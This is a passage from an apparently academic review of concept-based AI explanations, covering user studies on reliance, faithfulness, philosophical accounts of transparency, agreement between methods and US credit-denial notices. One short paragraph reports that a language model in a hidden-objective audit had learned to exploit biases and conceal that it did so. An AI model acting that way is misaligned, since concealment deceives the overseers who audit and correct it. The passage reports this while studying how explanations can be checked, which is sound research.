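Seeing concepts did not significantly improve participants' overall accuracy compared with seeing the AI's answer alone. But overall accuracy depends little on whether people resist bad advice, because the AI was wrong on only two emails in ten. On those emails, participants who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer. This improvement of 13 percentage points is useful, but it adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy, and the statistical evidence for it is thin (p = 0.047).

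Editing was more promising for the sparrows, whose features are easier to identify than the tone of an email. Participants were right 88 per cent of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79 per cent when they had not. After Bogani and colleagues excluded the one-third of this group who never edited anything, the rest were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. But people who choose to edit may be more careful. The team reply that the same exclusion made no difference for the emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. That argument is fair, but care might matter more when the relevant features are visible.

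In a smaller experiment, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that editing concepts improved lay participants' accuracy only when the model was inaccurate. The paper interprets its results as a sign that people trusted the model too much.

Nicolson's thesis also examines reliance among professionals. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations showed similar-looking parts of earlier scans, without named concepts. The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and practice may account for some of it because everyone completed the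 stages in the same order.

Nicolson measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a sonographer first says 20 weeks, the model says 24 and the sonographer settles on 23, the weight is (20 − 23)/(20 − 24) = 0.75. Moving towards the model counts as appropriate reliance if the model was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate, and as over-reliance if it was not. Under-reliance means not moving towards the model when its estimate was better.

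With explanations, the average weight rose from 0.64 to 0.70, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 66 to 69 per cent, and over-reliance fell from 12 to 10 per cent. Yet participants said they trusted the model less. Someone who looked only at their answers might have concluded that the explanations had failed, even though their decisions had improved slightly.

The averages also hide large differences between participants. Explanations reduced two participants' errors by 7.1 days each, but increased four others' errors by up to 4.6 days. Nicolson suggests that trust fell because the explanations did not match how sonographers judge a scan. One participant, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". But the participant whose error rose most had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate, so a mismatch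 cannot explain every case. The study had only ten participants, too few to show who is likely to benefit.

The model's average error was 9.4 days, much lower than the clinicians'. If it does well by using features that clinicians do not normally consider, a faithful explanation will look strange to them. Designers could restore clinicians' trust by making the explanation more familiar, but it would then misdescribe the model.

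### Whether readers can detect an unfaithful explanation

Readers can sometimes notice that an explanation is wrong about the picture. For example, they can see the mistake if a model detects a striped chest on a plain-chested sparrow. But participants in the sparrow study changed only 33 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts, compared with 5 per cent of the correct ones. They had some ability to tell wrong concepts from correct ones, but they missed, or chose to leave, most of the errors.

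An error about the model is harder to detect. Suppose two networks label the same photograph "zebra", one because of the stripes and the other because of the grass, and both come with the explanation "stripes, high importance". The explanation is faithful only to the first network, but the reader sees the same thing in both cases. The reader can't tell the difference without a further test, such as showing each network a photograph of a zebra on tarmac.

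Readers can judge whether an explanation makes sense to them, but relying on that judgment can lead them to accept bad advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often increased people's reliance on an AI even when its predictions were wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes more mixed findings on trust. Incorrect explanations raised trust in some experiments and lowered it in others when they were obviously poor. They also reduced accuracy on classification tasks, particularly among non-experts. In one experiment on architectural styles, they left people worse at the task after the AI's help ended.

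An explanation can therefore be worse than no explanation. But the experiments measured how accurately people and the AI worked together, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out, so they do not establish that people misunderstood the model. Participants may have followed the AI too readily, or learned something false about architecture, without forming any view of how the AI worked. The same problem affects positive results. A list of sparrow features might help people mainly by telling them what to look for in a bird, even if the model used other features.

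An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the model and its predictions the same, varying only how faithful the explanations are, and asking people to predict the model's output on new inputs. Some of those inputs should show one concept without another that usually accompanies it, as the zebra on tarmac does. Otherwise, a reader who believes an unfaithful explanation could still predict every output correctly.

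## Whether an imperfect proxy still makes a model more transparent

Researchers have found errors or omissions in every kind of concept explanation described so far. Whether a flawed explanation can still make a model more transparent depends on what transparency means. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that the word can mean either a property of an AI system or what people are in a position to know about it. A post-hoc explanation does not change the network's weights, so it can add transparency only in the second sense.

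### Three kinds of transparency

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides this knowledge into three kinds. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program follows, or the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and the data. People can have one kind without the others. For example, cosmologists who knew what two standard software packages were meant to calculate found errors in the code only when they compared the results. And when cosmic rays corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope, no one can find the fault by studying the algorithm or the code.

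An engineer can trace how every unit of a small neural network responds to a photograph and still lack functional transparency, because the arithmetic doesn't show what rule the network has learned. "Stripes, high importance for zebra" supplies part of such a rule, but not how stripes combine with other concepts. Creel judges LIME similarly. LIME might explain a diagnosis of flu by listing sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. The diagnostic model doesn't itself produce this list, but the list describes how the model behaves for patients like this one, so Creel counts it as a coarse form of functional transparency.

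Concept explanations give little structural transparency. A concept vector belongs to a particular layer, and an attribution graph traces some of the steps between layers, but most readers receive only a bare statement that leaves out both the layer and the steps.

Concept-based explanations can sometimes give run transparency by revealing something about the training data. When Google researchers generated pictures of what a network recognised as a dumbbell, the pictures included arms, perhaps because none of its training images showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. Creel classes this as run transparency. Similarly, the discovery that players' jerseys mattered to an image classifier's "basketball" label revealed a pattern in the training images.

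Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, which they think people need to know to ensure that it is safe. This is a fair criticism of most concept explanations, but it means only that their functional transparency is limited. If an explanation is true, someone who learns from it that a classifier relies on jerseys knows more about the classifier's rule than before.

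### Useful falsehoods

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that even this proviso is too strict. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet this standard for the decisions of an opaque network. He proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which people can gain from something literally false. An underground railway map distorts the distances between stations, which makes the railway easier for passengers to understand. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false.

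Páez takes this idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods". For Elgin, a model can be "true enough" because it is approximately true, wrong only in irrelevant respects, or wrong only in cases nobody cares about. A concept explanation that implies a zebra score of 7.5 when the network's score is 8.1 may be true enough because it is approximately true. One that is accurate for zebras but not for taxis may be true enough for someone who only wants to know about zebras.

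Applied to concept explanations, the argument has three premises:

1. People can gain understanding from an account that is partly false.
2. The explanation is false only in ways that do not matter for its purpose.
3. The people who use it know where it stops being reliable.

Much of science relies on idealisation, so it is hard to deny that people can learn from partly false accounts. But on Elgin's view, a model has to represent the thing it is about. If a direction labelled "grass" actually tracks stripes, it does not represent the network's use of grass at all, so the label is an error rather than a simplification. The argument from idealisation can therefore justify accepting an explanation that omits a concept or gives a slightly inaccurate score, but not one that mislabels a concept.

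The limits of concept explanations are also less well understood than those of scientific idealisations. Engineers know that Newtonian physics breaks down near the speed of light, and that this doesn't matter for a bridge. A TCAV score comes with a significance test, but with no indication of when the concept vector will mislead. Some methods do better, such as ICE, which measures how much of a class score its concepts leave out, and attribution graphs, which include error terms. But neither shows whether the concepts have the right names.

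Páez insists that proxies be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations", so his defence covers fewer existing explanations than it first appears to.

He also thinks understanding requires more than knowing a correct fact. Someone who has heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, does not understand why the warming is happening. Similarly, a reader may know that stripes matter but not know how the network would label a striped sofa.

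For this reason, Páez prefers simplified models of the whole system to methods such as LIME, which only relate inputs to outputs. A surrogate that multiplies each concept's strength by its importance is closer to what he wants. Readers can change a strength and work out the new score, although that score will be only as accurate as the surrogate.

### Reasons for a decision

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends simple explanations for the narrower purpose of judging whether a decision was justified. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for its reasons, not for an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that a machine doing a person's job should normally meet the same standard. In many cases, an explanation does not have to match the internal computation, as long as it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour much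 better than chance, including on new inputs.

A concept-based explanation can give ordinary reasons for what a system does, as if the system had beliefs and goals. For example, one network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this can see it is a bad reason without knowing anything about the network's weights.

Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation. They need one when the simple explanation does not predict reliably. When a system is too simple to make anything resembling a decision, they can expect a full account of how it works. People may also need more when a system relies on a surprising correlation. For example, it might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A reviewer who did not know this could not judge whether a recommendation based on the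 correlation was sound. Engineers who want to repair, control or improve a system also need to know how it works.

Being able to predict a model's output with the help of an explanation is too low a standard for transparency. In the scene-recognition experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people with concept lists predicted the network's choice much better than chance, but so did people who saw only example images, so the concepts probably contributed little. A better test would be how much more accurately people predict the output with the explanation than without it.

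Zerilli also sees no reason to think that a machine's "reasons" are a worse guide to its behaviour than a person's are, partly because the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. Assuming that a system has no such motives was reasonable for networks that assign risk scores, but it is not safe for language models. The model in the hidden-objective audit described earlier had learned to exploit biases and conceal that it was doing so.

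### Explanations separate from the model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and people cannot trust it because they do not know which cases it gets wrong.

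An explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Stripes added 6 points to the zebra score" can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything else the network computed. The argument that explanations must be wrong therefore works only against those meant to reproduce the whole model. The point about 90 per cent agreement is stronger. If 1,000 people each received an explanation, at least 100 of the explanations would be wrong, and the recipients could not tell which. More could be wrong, because a stand-in can match the model's output for a different reason.

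Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS depends on race, based on a linear model of its scores that included race. But most such tools rely on age and criminal history, which correlate with race, so a proxy could use race and predict a tool's outputs fairly accurately even if the tool itself did not use race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond these correlations. She would call such proxies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

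Zerilli replies that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reveal a real correlation. However, a defendant who relied on it to learn whether the tool had used race as an input would reach the wrong conclusion. Testing the explanation on people whose race and criminal history did not follow the usual pattern would expose the error. Accurate prediction is therefore a good standard only if the tests include such people.

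Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly. One, produced by an algorithm called CORELS, predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

This model was about as accurate on data from a Florida county as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least requiring organisations to report how well interpretable models perform.

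Her case is strong for criminal risk scores and loans, where the inputs already have a clear meaning. It is weaker for photographs and text, because a model must first turn pixels or words into properties that people can name. Concept bottleneck models attempt this, but their concept scores can carry information that the concept names don't describe. Nobody has built an interpretable model that can do everything a large language model can.

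### Agreement between methods

People who must use an opaque model still need some way to decide which explanations to trust. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two tests of consistency. Each method should give similar explanations for similar models or decisions, and different explanations for different ones. Several methods with the same goal should then agree with one another. If A(x) and B(x) are two methods' explanations of the same decision, this means that

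distance between A(x) and φ(B(x)) < ε,

where φ converts the second explanation into the same form as the first, and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. Popular methods often fail these tests. Many heat maps look much the same for trained and untrained networks, for example, and some studies have found that LIME rarely agrees with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. Suppose two methods each judge whether a network uses a concept, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in 4 out of 68 cases, or about 6 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, they are still wrong 20 per cent of the time when they agree.

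Concept methods can easily share a flaw. In the savanna example, the classifier-based and pattern-based vectors for "grass" are identical because both come from the same pictures of grass with zebras. In the skin-cancer audit, three of the four methods attributed importance to the microscope lens, so a majority vote would probably have been wrong.

Testing each method for consistency does not solve this problem. Suppose one network computes its zebra score from stripes, as 3h₁, and another computes it from grass, as 3h₂. If h₁ and h₂ are equal in every test photograph, the networks' outputs are identical. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs will usually be enough to measure how different two models are. By that measure these two networks are the same, so a method that attributes both scores to stripes passes the test even though it is wrong about one of them. Schuster and Boge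 allow that the measure could also take architecture into account, but these networks might have the same architecture too.

Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be wrong. They also note that existing studies show only that failing the tests undermines trust, not that passing them makes an explanation more likely to be correct. The proposal is therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them. Agreement between methods should increase confidence only when they rely on different data or assumptions.

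### What a credit-denial notice has to get right

What an explanation must get right can depend partly on its purpose, as US lending rules show. Since 1976, a lender that refuses someone credit has had to send a notice stating the "principal reasons". As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the official interpretation requires these reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and to include every principal one. Lenders cannot cite a factor that merely correlates with those in the model, however well it predicts the decision. But they can choose their own method of selecting reasons, and they do not have to give exact importance scores or say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

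The notices have two main purposes. One is to discourage discrimination by making lenders reveal the basis of their decisions, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. The other is to help applicants improve their applications or correct mistakes in their records.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

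Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice helps determine the right reference profile. Applicants need to know where they fell short of approval, so they should be compared with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure. An applicant's biggest shortfall against this stronger profile may not be what prevented approval.

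The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
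| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and credit inquiries, because these have the largest Shapley shares. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the risk score more. If the lender's records overstated the share of available credit the applicant was using, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry.

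Ranking factors by the last column would solve this problem but create another. If the 4-point penalty applied when either factor was bad, and both were, correcting only one would change nothing, so both would get a value of zero. Neither the rules nor the purposes of the notice establish which method is better, so lenders have to justify their choice.

The names of the factors are clear here because they come from financial records. A lender that based its reasons on concept vectors would also have to show that each vector matched its label.

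### Hypotheses and reasons

An applicant who receives such a notice usually cannot run the model to check it. A developer can, and so can use much less reliable explanations. Suppose that a method lists 20 possible shortcuts in a wolf classifier, of which only five are real. The developer can add or remove snow and the other suspected features in test photographs to separate the five real shortcuts from the 15 false ones. The list suggests what to test, but the tests establish which shortcuts are real. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) illustrates its case for post-hoc methods with scientific discovery, where people can also test what an explanation suggests.

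If a lender drew its reasons at random from an equally unreliable list, three in four would be false. Applicants could check whether their records were accurate, but not whether the model had used the factors named in the notice. Some might spend months paying off a debt that had not affected the decision.

Developers and applicants also need protection from different errors. For a developer, a false lead wastes one experiment, but a shortcut that the explanation omits may remain in the model. Shanklin and colleagues similarly warn that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of a mistake and misdirect attempts to fix it. For an applicant, a false reason does more harm than the omission of a minor one.

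Someone with access to the model therefore has to test the explanation for an applicant before the lender sends the notice. If an interpretable model predicts defaults equally well, the lender could avoid much of this work by using and publishing that model. Applicants could then recalculate their own scores and see which changes would have led to approval.
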